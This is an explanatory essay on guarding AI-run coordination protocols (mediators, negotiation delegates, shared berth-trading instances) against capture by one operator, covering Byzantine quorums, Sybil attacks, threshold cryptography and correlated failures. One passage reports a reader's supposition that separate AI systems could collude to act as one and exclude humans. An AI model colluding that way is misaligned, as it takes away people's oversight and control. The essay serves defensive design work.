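# Federated and open coordination protocols as a defence against capture by a single operator

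## What a coordination protocol is and how one operator could capture it

A coordination protocol is a shared set of rules and message formats that parties use to make agreements, record them and check that everyone keeps to them. The parties may be people, companies or states, and AI systems can increasingly speak for them. A delegate is an AI system that acts for one party. A mediator is a system that hears several parties and proposes or records agreements between them. Whoever runs the mediator could bias it. One proposed defence is to publish the protocol, open it to outside audit, and have several independent bodies each run a copy of the system. No copy would have special status, not even the protocol designers' own.

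### What the systems would do

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, describes a range of coordination designs. In its design for facilitation, an AI system briefly interviews anywhere from 3 to 300 people in private, maps where they agree and disagree, and circulates proposals until one has broad backing. In automated negotiation, each party tells its own delegate what it wants. The delegates then negotiate through a neutral mediator, which searches for deals that all sides would be happy with.

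Arbitration starts earlier, when the parties sign a contract with a clause that sends disputes to an AI adjudicator. The adjudicator gathers evidence, explains its ruling and can release money from escrow (funds held back until the terms are met). A losing party can pay for a deeper automated review, or pay more for human auditors. Confidential monitoring is for deals that nobody can check without reading secrets. An AI auditor reads one company's internal data, answers questions that both companies have agreed on, reports to both, and then deletes the data.

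Parts of this are already in use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents from the firm Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within limits Walmart has set, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in which 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Each pair had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediators were better than the novices at reducing negative emotion, and they suggested more trade-offs. Their advantage in finding deals that were good for both sides was only marginally significant. The human mediators were crowd workers, so the study leaves open how the AI would compare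 with a professional.

### Why running the mediator confers power

A mediator is useful because people tell it things they would not tell each other. Forethought wants one that can hear private information without leaking it, and a delegate that trusts the mediator to do this has good reason to reveal its real limits. The system's operator could look up more of these limits as it handles more disputes. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents a system that prepares people for a mediation by talking privately with all the negotiators at once, which no human mediator can do. This removes delay and cost, but it also puts everything the negotiators confide in one place.

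Then there is the choice of which deal to propose. Hale and Gratch's scoring rule gives a feel for what that choice is worth. Each side spread 100 points over the things it wanted. The AI buyer put 57 on a refund and 16 on getting the seller's bad review of it taken down. The average human seller put about 39 on refusing the refund and 30 on getting the buyer's review taken down. Suppose both reviews come down and nobody apologises:

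| Deal | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 73 | 30 |
| Partial refund, counted at half value | about 45 | about 50 |
| No refund | 16 | 69 |
| Either side walks away | 0 | 0 |

Both sides would do better with any of the three deals than with no deal. A mediator that has the weights can propose whichever deal its operator prefers, and the parties will see a reasonable offer without learning that the other two were possible.

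The AI mediator in the experiment had both sets of points. Its neutrality came from an instruction in its prompt. A smaller model rated each moment from one to ten for whether to step in, and any score over seven triggered a message. An operator could favour sellers by rewording the prompt or moving the threshold, without having to break into anything.

Operators also decide who may take part, and they keep the record. An arbitrator rules on what the parties agreed, so anyone who can alter a date or a quantity in the stored agreement can influence the ruling without bribing the arbitrator. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2023) names two of these powers as they appear on the Internet. A third party that people cannot avoid can watch what they do (the "panopticon effect") and shape or refuse it (the "chokepoint effect").

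Forethought suggests that a "trusted third-party" run the mediator in ordinary negotiations. For higher stakes, it suggests cryptographic security and transparent code, but concedes that the security this would need is not possible today. For now, much therefore depends on whether the third party can be trusted.

### Instances, operators and three ways to arrange them

An instance is one running copy of the system that implements the protocol, and its operator is the person or organisation that runs it. The builder is whoever designed the protocol and wrote its first software, whether or not they also run an instance.

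Capture happens when one party gains the power to bend the protocol to its own ends against the interests of the other participants, even if it uses that power only years later or never. An operator's honest mistake is not capture, however much damage it does. An instance is privileged if the others cannot do without it, overrule it or replace it, and whoever runs one is already close to capturing the protocol.

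Centralization is a broader idea, which Nottingham defines as a state in which one entity, or a small group, can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from some function of the Internet. Some centralization is harmless or even necessary. The system that turns website names into network addresses has a single root, because otherwise the same name could lead to different places. Card payments benefit from being handled by a few specialists. A central body can also protect minorities, if it is accountable.

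Three arrangements matter here:

- In a central arrangement one operator runs everything. Amazon's marketplace is an example: sellers' pricing programs compete there all day, on terms that Amazon sets.
- In a federated arrangement, separately run instances work together under common rules. Email is the familiar case. Anyone may run a mail server, and a message from a university's server reaches a customer of Google's.
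- In a peer-to-peer arrangement the participants' own machines deal with each other directly, as in BitTorrent, where each user's computer passes pieces of a file to the others.

A protocol can be peer-to-peer or open and still give some operators power over others. Two peers who have never met usually need a third party to introduce them, and that third party can become a chokepoint. Email is open to anyone, but Nottingham points out that spam defences have made a small mail server a burden to run, and that a small operator has little recourse if a large one decides its mail is unwanted. Running a service on many machines doesn't guarantee that it has many operators either. A big cloud company has spare machines in many places but one codebase, one control system and one management, so seven copies of a mediator in its data centres, under its control, still have only one operator.

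Reid and colleagues apply "federated governance" to any setting where several organisations deploy agents under a common framework, even if a single platform dictates it, so Amazon's marketplace qualifies. When the concern is capture, a system should count as federated only if it has separate operators.

### The case for federation

Forethought compares centralised and decentralised designs for only one tool, "background networking", and does not argue for federation in general. In background networking, AI helpers look for people who would gain from knowing each other. Forethought thinks either design could work and is unsure which is better, though it expects decentralised versions to be more portable. Portability is the ability to move identity, data and relationships to another operator without the old operator's help.

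Forethought also worries that confidential coordination tools could help price-fixers, crime rings and people planning a coup. An operator that can exclude a cartel can also exclude a rival, so a protocol that gives no single operator this power needs another way to deal with cartels. To guard against capture, Forethought proposes "charter tech", AI tools that read an institution's rules, forecast who could exploit them and suggest safer wording. It adds that the same analysis would give an attacker a list of loopholes if only a few people had access to it.

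The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) is much less neutral in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, which asks for four things from AI infrastructure in general. Tiering means users must prove who and where they are before they reach the most dangerous capabilities, while the rest stays open to everyone. Privacy means operators can prove what their machines are running without being able to read what users do on them. Federation means local stewards are in charge and connect through open protocols, with no company in control of the whole. Portability means people can take their accumulated history to a competitor, as they would a phone number.

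Portability matters most in Stanger's argument, because a person who cannot leave has no way to enforce the other three promises. Stanger bases the argument against leaving oversight to the builder on Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 and whose funding eventually passed $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that when a company sets up its own watchdog, it keeps control of the watchdog's remit and lifespan.

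Stanger would have public libraries run many of the instances. The United States has roughly 9,000 such libraries, each under local control, and they already share catalogues and lend across systems with no company in charge. Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 civil-society institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and a full national build $50 billion to $75 billion over five. The evidence that this would work is weaker than Stanger suggests. The essay's main example is Taiwan, where the digital ministry brought 447 citizens together online in 2024 to deliberate about deepfake scams, and legislation followed within months. The consultation was impressive, but a single ministry convened it, so it is little evidence of whether separately run AI systems can hold one another to an agreement.

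Stanger takes the basic unit of the design from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Tang and Green want many small AI systems that a community can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off", as The Living Library's *Civic AI* puts it. They call each one a Kami, after the Japanese spirit that belongs to a single river or grove. Software isn't naturally tied to a place, so its makers have to build in limits. The project's website, Civic AI, lists caps on computing power and reach, an expiry date, and a pact under which no system widens its scope without new authority and local consent.

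One worked example on the site is a flood-relief assistant with a six-week licence. It belongs to a regional treaty that sets data formats and how appeals are handled. The assistant passes cross-border housing problems up to a regional system and gives its maps and records to the housing office before it shuts down. Tang and Green want treaties to govern relations between such systems, with no ruler over them. Twice a year, operators would practise handing over to a successor. The main measure of success would be "exit readiness", meaning whether a system can retire without trapping the community that relies on it. Tang and Green apply this to founders too, and propose term limits for named stewards because, they argue, a service that cannot outlive its makers has become a dependency.

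Tang presented the idea to Google DeepMind in a talk, *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*. A reader commented beneath the published text that a population of modest, bounded AIs looks unstable because systems that seek power tend to gain more of it. The reader added that even AIs that start out separate could agree to act as one and exclude humans. Another reader replied that nobody knows how fast this would happen. The objection matters for coordination protocols because separate operators protect against capture only while their instances behave separately.

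### Seven shipping lines

In a simple example, seven shipping lines share a port with too few berths. Each line has a delegate that knows what a day's delay would cost the line. Each line also runs one instance of a protocol for trading berth times. The first line is the builder, because it designed the protocol and wrote the software, and it also operates instance one.

Suppose the fourth line needs a berth on Tuesday and the sixth would give one up for a price. Each delegate discloses its limit only to its own line's instance, and the instances exchange offers. Once both lines accept, the deal goes to all seven instances. Each checks that the berth is free and the acceptances are genuine, then signs. When five have signed, the deal enters the shared record. Five is the quorum, the number of instances that must agree for a decision to count as the whole group's. The standard proofs allow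 for two dishonest instances in seven.

Formally, instance one has no special privileges. The other six can carry on if it goes offline, they can outvote it, and any of them can do its job. The drawback for the lines is that a single mediator with access to all seven limits might have found a three-way swap that the separate instances will miss.

### Nine routes to capture

Nottingham warns that efforts to decentralize often just move the centralization elsewhere, such as into governance or implementation. The builder of the berth protocol could try to centralize control in at least nine such places.

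1. Running most of the instances. The builder could host the software for lines that would rather not bother, or buy them. Where anyone may join, one party can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who looked into Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

2. Signing keys and software updates. A signing key is the secret with which a publisher marks a release as genuine. If all seven lines install whatever the builder signs, the builder can change seven instances overnight, and the quorum will approve whatever the new code approves.

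3. The identity directory, which says which cryptographic key belongs to which line. Whoever edits it can enter a false key for the fourth line and then speak in its name. According to Reid and colleagues the technical standards for identifying AI agents without a central authority are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. The first company to fill that gap will be hard to avoid.

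4. The membership list. This decides which instances count towards the quorum. Strike off two awkward lines, or admit four friendly ones, and the same voting rule gives different results.

5. The specification, the document that defines what a correct instance does. A builder who can amend it alone can declare a rival's software non-compliant, or add a feature that only its own software supports.

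6. The AI model inside each instance. Seven independent operators may all rent the same model from the same company, and if that model leans towards one line's offers, it leans that way seven times. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several instances fail together because they share a supplier, program, model or owner. Reid and colleagues expect organisations to draw on the same few commercial models, and note that none can tell what its counterparties use unless the common agreement forces disclosure.

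7. The default client, meaning the program that most people open to use the protocol. It can send newcomers to instance one and bury the other six in a settings menu. Stanger makes a related point about AI agents on home computers: if the vendor writes the permissions and can revise them, moving the computation onto the owner's machine leaves the power where it was.

8. Money. Somebody pays the programmers and the auditors. Stanger once favoured universities as founders of a public system and gave up on them because they now depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits. Success can also feed on itself. Reid and colleagues describe a possible loop, not yet seen at scale, in which the more capable agents win better deals and spend the proceeds on becoming more capable still.

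9. Legal pressure from a state. A court or a security agency can order an operator to hand over private positions or block a participant, and may forbid it to tell anyone. If all seven lines have their servers in one country, a single government can reach the whole quorum, and the builder may have had no say in it.

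## What can be proved about systems with no privileged instance

The berth protocol's rule of five signatures out of seven comes from research on fault-tolerant computers. A machine with several processors can run the same calculation on all of them, take a majority vote and ignore one that breaks. This method fails when the broken processor sends different answers to different processors. A dishonest operator can do this deliberately, so the same mathematics applies.

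### Agreement when some instances lie

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the difficulty as a story about generals who have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave. Engineers now use the term "Byzantine fault" for a fault in which a component may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different parties.

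Three generals can't guarantee that loyal lieutenants will obey a loyal commander and act on the same order if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. He must attack if Lieutenant 2 is the liar, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey whatever order he gets directly from the commander. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

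The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then each play the parts of two of the six, and a single traitor among the three would control only two parts. The method would therefore let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already proved this bound in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Until then, engineers generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor.

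In a group of four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, the loyal ones can agree even if one of the four is a traitor. The lieutenants tell one another what they heard from the commander, and each follows the majority. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three reports and so make the same choice.

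Unforgeable signatures make the task easier because the lieutenants can show each other the actual orders. A commander who signs both "attack" and "retreat" is plainly a traitor. With signed messages, loyal generals can agree on what a commander said however many traitors there are. If the group then votes on its plan, the loyal members must still outnumber the traitors. Tolerating f traitors therefore takes 2f + 1 members, the number Pease and colleagues give for systems with signatures.

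A lieutenant has to know when to stop waiting for more messages, so the solution by Lamport and colleagues works only if message delay has a known maximum and clocks roughly agree. Nobody can guarantee such a maximum across the public Internet, especially when a participant might be slowing the traffic deliberately.

### Why seven instances need five signatures

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a method for networks in which messages may arrive late, out of order or not at all. The number of instances it needs follows from a short argument.

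Take n instances, of which up to f may be dishonest. The dishonest ones may never reply, so the system has to be able to act on n − f replies. That makes n − f the size of a quorum. Two quorums of this size must share at least

(n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f

members. Up to f of the shared members may be dishonest and willing to sign two contradictory deals. To be sure that at least one shared member is honest, n − 2f must be greater than f. So n must be greater than 3f, which means at least 3f + 1.

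With seven instances, f is 2, a quorum is 5 and any two quorums share at least 3 members. Suppose lines one and two are dishonest and try to sell the same Tuesday berth to lines four and five. They show one sale to lines three, four and six, and collect five signatures including their own. The other sale can be signed only by lines five and seven and the two dishonest lines, so it gets four signatures and fails. If the protocol had required only four signatures, both sales could have gone through.

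Computer scientists call the guarantee against contradictory records safety, and the guarantee that the system keeps making decisions liveness. Among seven instances, the choice of quorum trades one against the other:

| Signatures required | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Dishonest instances tolerated without contradictory records | Silent instances tolerated without a standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
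| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Requiring six signatures instead of five would be more cautious, but it would let any two lines stop all trade by refusing to sign, instead of the three needed with five. Five lines acting together are already a quorum and can record whatever they like, so this kind of protocol offers no protection against a large enough majority.

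Signatures don't lower the bound here, because an honest instance cannot tell whether another instance is slow or will never reply. If messages were signed and their delay had a known limit, seven instances could tolerate three dishonest members instead of two. Castro and Liskov had a good reason not to rely on such a limit. Earlier systems expelled members that seemed too slow, so an attacker could get an honest member expelled by delaying its messages. In Castro and Liskov's method, delay can hold up a decision but cannot produce two contradictory ones. The method still requires that delays not grow forever, because no method of this kind can guarantee a decision if delays have no limit.

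One instance at a time acts as the "primary" and proposes the order in which the others handle requests. If it stalls, the others replace it with the next instance in a fixed rotation. The primary is unprivileged in the sense that it can be replaced, but it has some say over who comes first when two shipping lines want the same berth at the same moment.

The method also requires every instance to get the same result from the same input. Checking whether a berth is free meets this condition, but asking a language model for a good deal usually doesn't, because its answer can vary between runs. The instances can vote on a deal that one model has proposed, and each can check it against fixed rules, but if each generated its own deal, the deals might not match.

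### When each instance chooses whom to rely on

So far every instance has had the same list of seven members. Mazières proposed federated Byzantine agreement in *The Stellar Consensus Protocol*, where each instance chooses which others it relies on and there is no common list. The payment network Stellar has used it since 2015.

*Simplified SCP* (Mazières, Losa and Gafni, 2019) describes a protocol in which each instance names one or more "quorum slices", sets of instances whose agreement is enough to convince it. A quorum is a set that contains at least one slice for each of its honest members. If all instances choose the same slices, this is ordinary Byzantine agreement. Otherwise, safety is defined for pairs of instances. Two honest instances are "intertwined" if every quorum containing one shares an honest member with every quorum containing the other. The protocol can guarantee agreement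 only between intertwined instances.

Suppose lines one to four work mainly in the Atlantic, and each relies on itself and any two of the other three. Lines five to seven work in the Pacific, and each relies on itself and one other Pacific line. Lines one, two and three are a quorum, and so are lines five and six. These two quorums share no members, so they can sell the same berth to different buyers even if nobody lies. *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* (2019) makes the general point that carelessly formed slices can make agreement fail. Losa, Gafni and Mazières show that Stellar could contain several separate clusters, each agreeing internally.

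The lines could fix this by having each Pacific line also require two Atlantic lines. Every quorum would then include at least three of the four Atlantic lines, so any two quorums would share at least two of them, enough to tolerate one dishonest Atlantic line. But three Atlantic lines could still make any decision without the Pacific lines, which could decide nothing on their own. If all seven lines freely chose to put the builder in every slice, instance one could stop every decision, and it would have gained that privilege without a vote.

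Stellar's designers assume that the institutions people care about will be linked closely enough to prevent any of them from diverging. Lokhava, Losa and colleagues (2019) call this the "Internet hypothesis" in *Fast and secure global payments with Stellar*. The proofs don't establish that institutions will behave this way. In the configuration that *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019) examined, every slice had to cover five organisations.

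Federated agreement helps guard against capture because running more machines need not bring more influence. In an example from Mazières and colleagues, Europe and China each contribute three nodes to every quorum, but China runs 1,000 nodes and Europe four. A lottery that gave every node an equal chance would choose a Chinese node as leader 99.6% of the time, so Stellar weights each node by how often it appears in the quorum slices that others have chosen.

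The other advantage of a federated system is that anyone can drop a partner without asking permission. With a fixed list, removing the builder takes a decision by a quorum, which may be hard to get if the builder and its allies have halted the system. In a federated system, each line can edit its own slices, but the lines must coordinate their edits or they may split the record.

People who run instances will sometimes have to edit their slices by hand to keep the system running. When Lokhava and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, they found that the conditions for progress were stricter than they had thought. Dishonest instances can keep delaying a decision just by manipulating the timing of their messages, until the people running other instances remove them from their slices.

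### Who counts as a member

Seven shipping lines know who the others are, but a protocol open to any company or AI agent needs another way to tell whether seven names belong to seven parties. If one dishonest party holds three of the seven names, it exceeds the limit of two dishonest instances.

Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that a large open system has no practical way to stop one party from posing as many without some central authority on identity. Newcomers could try to prove they are distinct by doing something that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But a participant with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest acceptable member can pass as a hundred members. And unless all the tests happen at the same moment, a single machine can pass them one after another and collect identities without limit.

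Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't prevent fake identities. If five members' approval is enough, five colluding members can bring in any number of fakes. Even a lone attacker with a minimal machine can get several identities accepted if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest members, the attacker can present a different name to each group of five and end up with 20 accepted identities.

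Some authority therefore has to limit membership, though it may not be an obvious one. Douceur points out that systems identifying machines by their Internet addresses depend on the body that allocates the addresses, and systems using keys built into hardware depend on the manufacturer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that certification usually means manual or in-person checks, which cost money and cause delays. Someone also has to cancel lost and stolen identities.

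Researchers have since tried to do without a certifier. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes defences that use the pattern of social connections, on the assumption that fake accounts have few links to real ones. Attacks at the edges of the network can defeat these. Other defences use "proof of personhood", for example by having people turn up in person to claim a pseudonym. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) notes that nobody has yet adopted such schemes on a large scale. They would also be of limited use to the shipping lines. One company can own five subsidiaries with five different directors, so a membership check for companies has to look at who owns them.

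Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, put the Sybil problem into a more general theory. They prove that agreement is impossible in a fully open system unless influence depends on some scarce resource, such as computing power or locked-up money. They then sort systems by how much the protocol can take for granted about who is taking part. The table gives the share of that resource, or of the members on a fixed list, that dishonest parties may hold when messages carry signatures:

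| What the protocol can take for granted | Example | Limit if maximum delay is known | Limit if delays are uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about participants | Bitcoin | below 1/2 | no guarantee possible |
| A changing list; some members may be offline | Ouroboros | below 1/2 | no guarantee possible |
| A changing list; all honest members are online | Algorand | below 1/2 | below 1/3 |
| A fixed list | Tendermint | below 1/2 | below 1/3 |

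Even if every participant is honest, a protocol cannot guarantee that it will both keep running and keep a single record when members may leave unannounced and messages may be late. If half the members go quiet, the rest cannot tell whether they have left or their messages are delayed. If the rest wait, they might wait forever, and if they carry on, the missing half might be doing the same and writing a different record. A coordination protocol that has to work over the Internet therefore needs a list of members, and its honest members need to stay online.

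Tying influence to money does not make cheats as easy to punish as one might hope. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) shows that where members may go offline without notice, an attacker strong enough to create contradictory records can also escape any penalty aimed at it alone.

It also favours the rich. In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether rewards could be designed to even out players' power over time. They call a system (m, ε, δ)-decentralized if at least m players run nodes and the most powerful player has at most 1 + ε times the power of the player at the δ-th percentile. Full decentralization means many players with equal power.

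Their argument depends on what they call the Sybil cost, which is how much more it costs one player to run several nodes than it costs several players to run one each. As far as they know, it is zero in open blockchains. Suppose rewards grow with the square root of a node's resources, to help small players. A player with 100 units earns 10 shares with one node but 100 shares with a hundred one-unit nodes, so the player splits its resources across many nodes. If the system then cuts rewards as the number of nodes rises, small players do better by pooling their resources under one operator. Only rewards strictly proportional to resources remove both incentives, and under that rule the gap between rich and poor closes only by luck.

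If one player starts with 10,000 times the resources of another, the chance that luck ever makes them equal is below about 1 in 100,000, even if a single reward can be worth a tenth of the richest player's initial resources. In a Bitcoin mining pool that Kwon and colleagues looked at, the median miner had less than 1/15,000 of the largest miner's computing power.

Despite the paper's title, Kwon and colleagues do not prove a strict impossibility. They say in a footnote that they have shown only that the probability of full decentralization is less than one. They also assume that everyone seeks profit and reinvests it in more power, whereas a shipping line would run an instance to get berths, even if nobody paid it to. Equal power is also a much higher standard than safety, which requires only that dishonest parties stay below a third. The result does rule out simply opening membership and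 expecting power to even out. Kwon and colleagues note that a trusted party that checks real identities could impose a Sybil cost, but they reject this because it contradicts decentralization. They leave open whether anyone can impose such a cost without a trusted party. A coordination protocol that accepted identity checks would again depend on whoever keeps the membership list.

### Splitting a key or a computation

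Copying a system to seven operators protects the record but not the secrets in it. Castro and Liskov say that their method does not stop a faulty instance from leaking what it knows. If all seven instances hold every line's private limits, any one of them could leak them all. Cryptographers have two methods for avoiding this, one for keys and one for whole computations.

A threshold signature scheme splits a signing key into shares. The seven lines can create the shares together, so that nobody ever holds the whole key, and any five can then produce a valid signature, but four cannot. Usually, the key is the height at which a curve of degree four crosses the vertical axis, and each of the seven lines holds one point on the curve. Five points determine the curve and therefore the key, while four leave every possible key equally likely. To sign, each line uses its share to make a partial signature,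 and anyone can combine five of these into a full signature without reconstructing the key.

In a threshold signature, the number of signers required has to be higher than the number of dishonest parties, or they could sign alone. It also can't be higher than the number of honest parties, or the dishonest ones could block every signature. The scheme therefore needs an honest majority. If the seven lines used threshold signatures for software releases, the builder could no longer push out an update alone, but somebody at the other lines would still have to read the code before signing.

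Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their private data and learn only the answer. Suppose the seven lines want to know what a day's delay would cost them in total. Each line splits its figure into seven random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each line then adds up the numbers it holds and announces the sum. The seven sums add up to the total, and no line has seen another's figure. Multiplication and comparison take more messages, but with these operations the parties can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

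How many parties must be honest depends on what they want guaranteed. Most of the limits for joint computation date from the 1980s. For seven instances:

| Goal | Honest instances needed |
|---|---|
| One consistent record when delays are uncertain | 5 |
| Threshold signature, with the threshold set at four | 4 |
| Joint computation that always finishes, secure even against unlimited computing power | 5 |
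| Joint computation that always finishes, with standard cryptography and known delays | 4 |
| Joint computation that keeps inputs secret but that any party can halt | 1 |

In the last row, a line would have to trust only itself, but a dishonest line can take the result and quit before the others receive it.

Joint computation would let the lines search for the three-way berth swap that separate instances would miss, without showing any operator all seven limits. The problem is small, since the inputs are only seven limits and a list of berths. Running a large language model this way takes far more computation than running it normally, so the method suits a fixed formula better than an AI mediator that reads long documents. It doesn't stop a line from entering a false limit. And if enough lines secretly pool their shares, they can read the others' figures undetected, whereas an instance that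 signs two contradictory deals leaves evidence.

### Seven instances and one shared weakness

All these results show that the record is safe if no more than f instances are dishonest. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that the proofs only count faults and do not assume that they are statistically independent. Independence matters when estimating how likely it is that no more than f instances are dishonest. Castro and Liskov assume independence, and they say that achieving it against a deliberate attacker would require different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators.

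Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of the seven instances, independently of the others. These are illustrative figures. The chance that at least three fall together is the sum, for k from 3 to 7, of

C(7, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(7 − k)

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k instances out of seven. It comes to about 0.4%. A single operator would have had a 5% chance of failure, so federation has cut the risk by a factor of 13.

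If there is also a 2% chance that one shared cause compromises all seven at once, such as a bad update that they all install, the total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0038, or about 2.4%. The federation is then only about twice as safe as the single operator.

Adding members hardly helps. With 13 instances, the system can tolerate four dishonest members, and the chance that five or more fail independently is about 0.03%. The 2% risk from the shared cause remains, however, so the total is about 2.0%. Keeping seven instances and halving the shared risk to 1% lowers the total to about 1.4%. The lines would do better to pay for a second, separately written version of the software than to recruit six more members who run the first.

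A shared weakness can break the bound without reaching every instance. *Pirateship* (2026), a paper on secure hardware in cloud data centres, recommends counting platforms instead of machines, because one flaw in a platform can expose every machine on it. If the seven instances are spread across three cloud companies, at least one company hosts three or more, and a breach there is enough to break the bound. With four companies and no more than two instances on each, the protocol survives the loss of any one company.

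Separately written software helps, but less than the simple calculation suggests. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* recalls classic experiments in which separate versions of a program often failed on the same inputs, because the specification was shared and some inputs were hard for everyone. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that AI models from one family can also fail identically, and *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) adds that using different providers or prompts doesn't prove independence, which has to be measured. Even quite different models can all be wrong if they read the same false document.

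### Who writes the rules, and whether the result is fair

Lamport and colleagues wanted the loyal generals to agree, and they wanted a few traitors to be unable to make them adopt a bad plan. Formalising the second requirement would have meant defining a bad plan, which they chose not to attempt. They asked only that the generals combine their opinions in a robust way, for instance by majority vote. They also noted that a faulty input device can supply a meaningless value, in which case agreement can at best ensure that every processor uses the same meaningless value.

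Later work has the same gap. Lokhava and colleagues call a protocol safe if honest nodes never reach different decisions and the decision was a valid input. The participants agree in advance on what "valid" means, but the proofs don't cover how they agree or who drafts the text.

Suppose the builder of the berth protocol is line one and writes a rule that the line with the lower number wins when two bids are equal. The rule is public, the software follows it exactly, and no instance is dishonest. Line one still wins every tie it enters, with at least five valid signatures on each deal.

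## Economic arguments about concentration, leaving and forking

The other six shipping lines don't have to accept a tie-break rule that favours line one. They can complain, and if that fails they can leave and set up their own protocol. How much a builder can get away with depends on how much the others would lose by leaving. In a network, they would mostly lose contact with those who stay.

### Why open networks gather around one operator

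A service has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people join. On a closed messaging service, this helps the operator because people join the service their friends use. Federation should remove that advantage. An email user can reach Gmail's customers from any server, so Gmail's size is no reason to choose Gmail. If one operator still dominates a federated network, something other than the network effect must be helping it.

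Cost is one possible explanation for concentration. Suppose an instance costs $10,000 a year for staff, security and dealing with abuse, plus $1 for each user. An operator with 500 users pays $21 per user, and one with 500,000 pays about $1.02. Large operators also see more spam and fraud, which helps them build better filters. Rosenthal came to doubt decentralised systems partly because of such economies of scale (*Moxie Marlinspike on decentralization*, 2020). He had spent nearly two decades building and running LOCKSS, a system for preserving digital documents that was meant to be completely decentralised but never quite was.

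Defaults can also concentrate users. Suppose the program most people use suggests instance one, half of all newcomers accept, and the rest spread evenly over the seven instances. Instance one then gets 1/2 + 1/14, or 57%, of the newcomers without offering anything better. Such an early lead tends to grow. Farrell and Newman (2019) point out in *Weaponised interdependence* that newcomers to a network are more likely to connect to members who already have many connections, and that central members learn more from their dealings, which attracts still more partners.

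An operator can also run a closed service on an open protocol. The chat standard XMPP lets separate services exchange messages, but federation is voluntary, and Nottingham notes that many of the largest services built on XMPP do not let their users message people on other services.

### How much harm an operator can impose

Users will put up with worse terms as long as the terms hurt them less than leaving would. Let V be the value of a user's contacts, r the share of that value which survives leaving, and S the cost of switching (time, fees, learning a new program). The most harm an operator can impose before the user leaves is

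S + (1 − r)V

If contacts are worth 100 and switching costs 10, the limit depends mainly on r:

| Share of contact value that survives leaving | Most harm the operator can impose |
|---|---|
| 0% | 110 |
| 20% | 90 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 80% | 30 |
| 100% (full interoperability) | 10 |

The two costs need different remedies. *The Web economy* (2011) separates network effects from other kinds of lock-in, such as cancellation fees or accessories that work with only one product. Portability lowers S, and interoperability raises r. With r at 20%, eliminating the switching cost would only lower the limit from 90 to 80. People can take a phone number to a competitor and lose nothing because phone companies already connect calls to each other's customers. The portable history that Stanger wants for AI users would help much less if they couldn't reach their old contacts from the new service.

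*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) cites research linking lower switching costs to higher user turnover and stronger competition, but notes that some economists doubt this holds everywhere.

Users may also keep both accounts, which economists call multi-homing. They keep their existing contacts when they open a second account, so they don't have to wait for their friends to move first. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, followed 276,431 academics on Twitter (now X) and found that 18% had opened an account on the rival service Bluesky by December 2024. They trained a classifier on simulated migrations to work out why each person had moved. It attributed 64% of the moves to the independent influence of individual contacts, and under 4% to a need for several contacts to move first.

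Most of these academics kept their Twitter accounts as insurance when they joined Bluesky. By early 2025 only 18.6% had deleted them, compared with 11.5% of those who hadn't joined. People who found their old contacts quickly also stayed longer. Following an extra 10 percentage points of their available contacts on the first day was associated with 16% more time on Bluesky. That fits the model, although keen users might both reconnect faster and stay longer.

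A coordination protocol can offer this kind of insurance only for some jobs. A shipping line could use two competing mediators, but it couldn't rely on two competing registers of berths, because if both sold the same berth for Tuesday, one buyer would have nowhere to dock.

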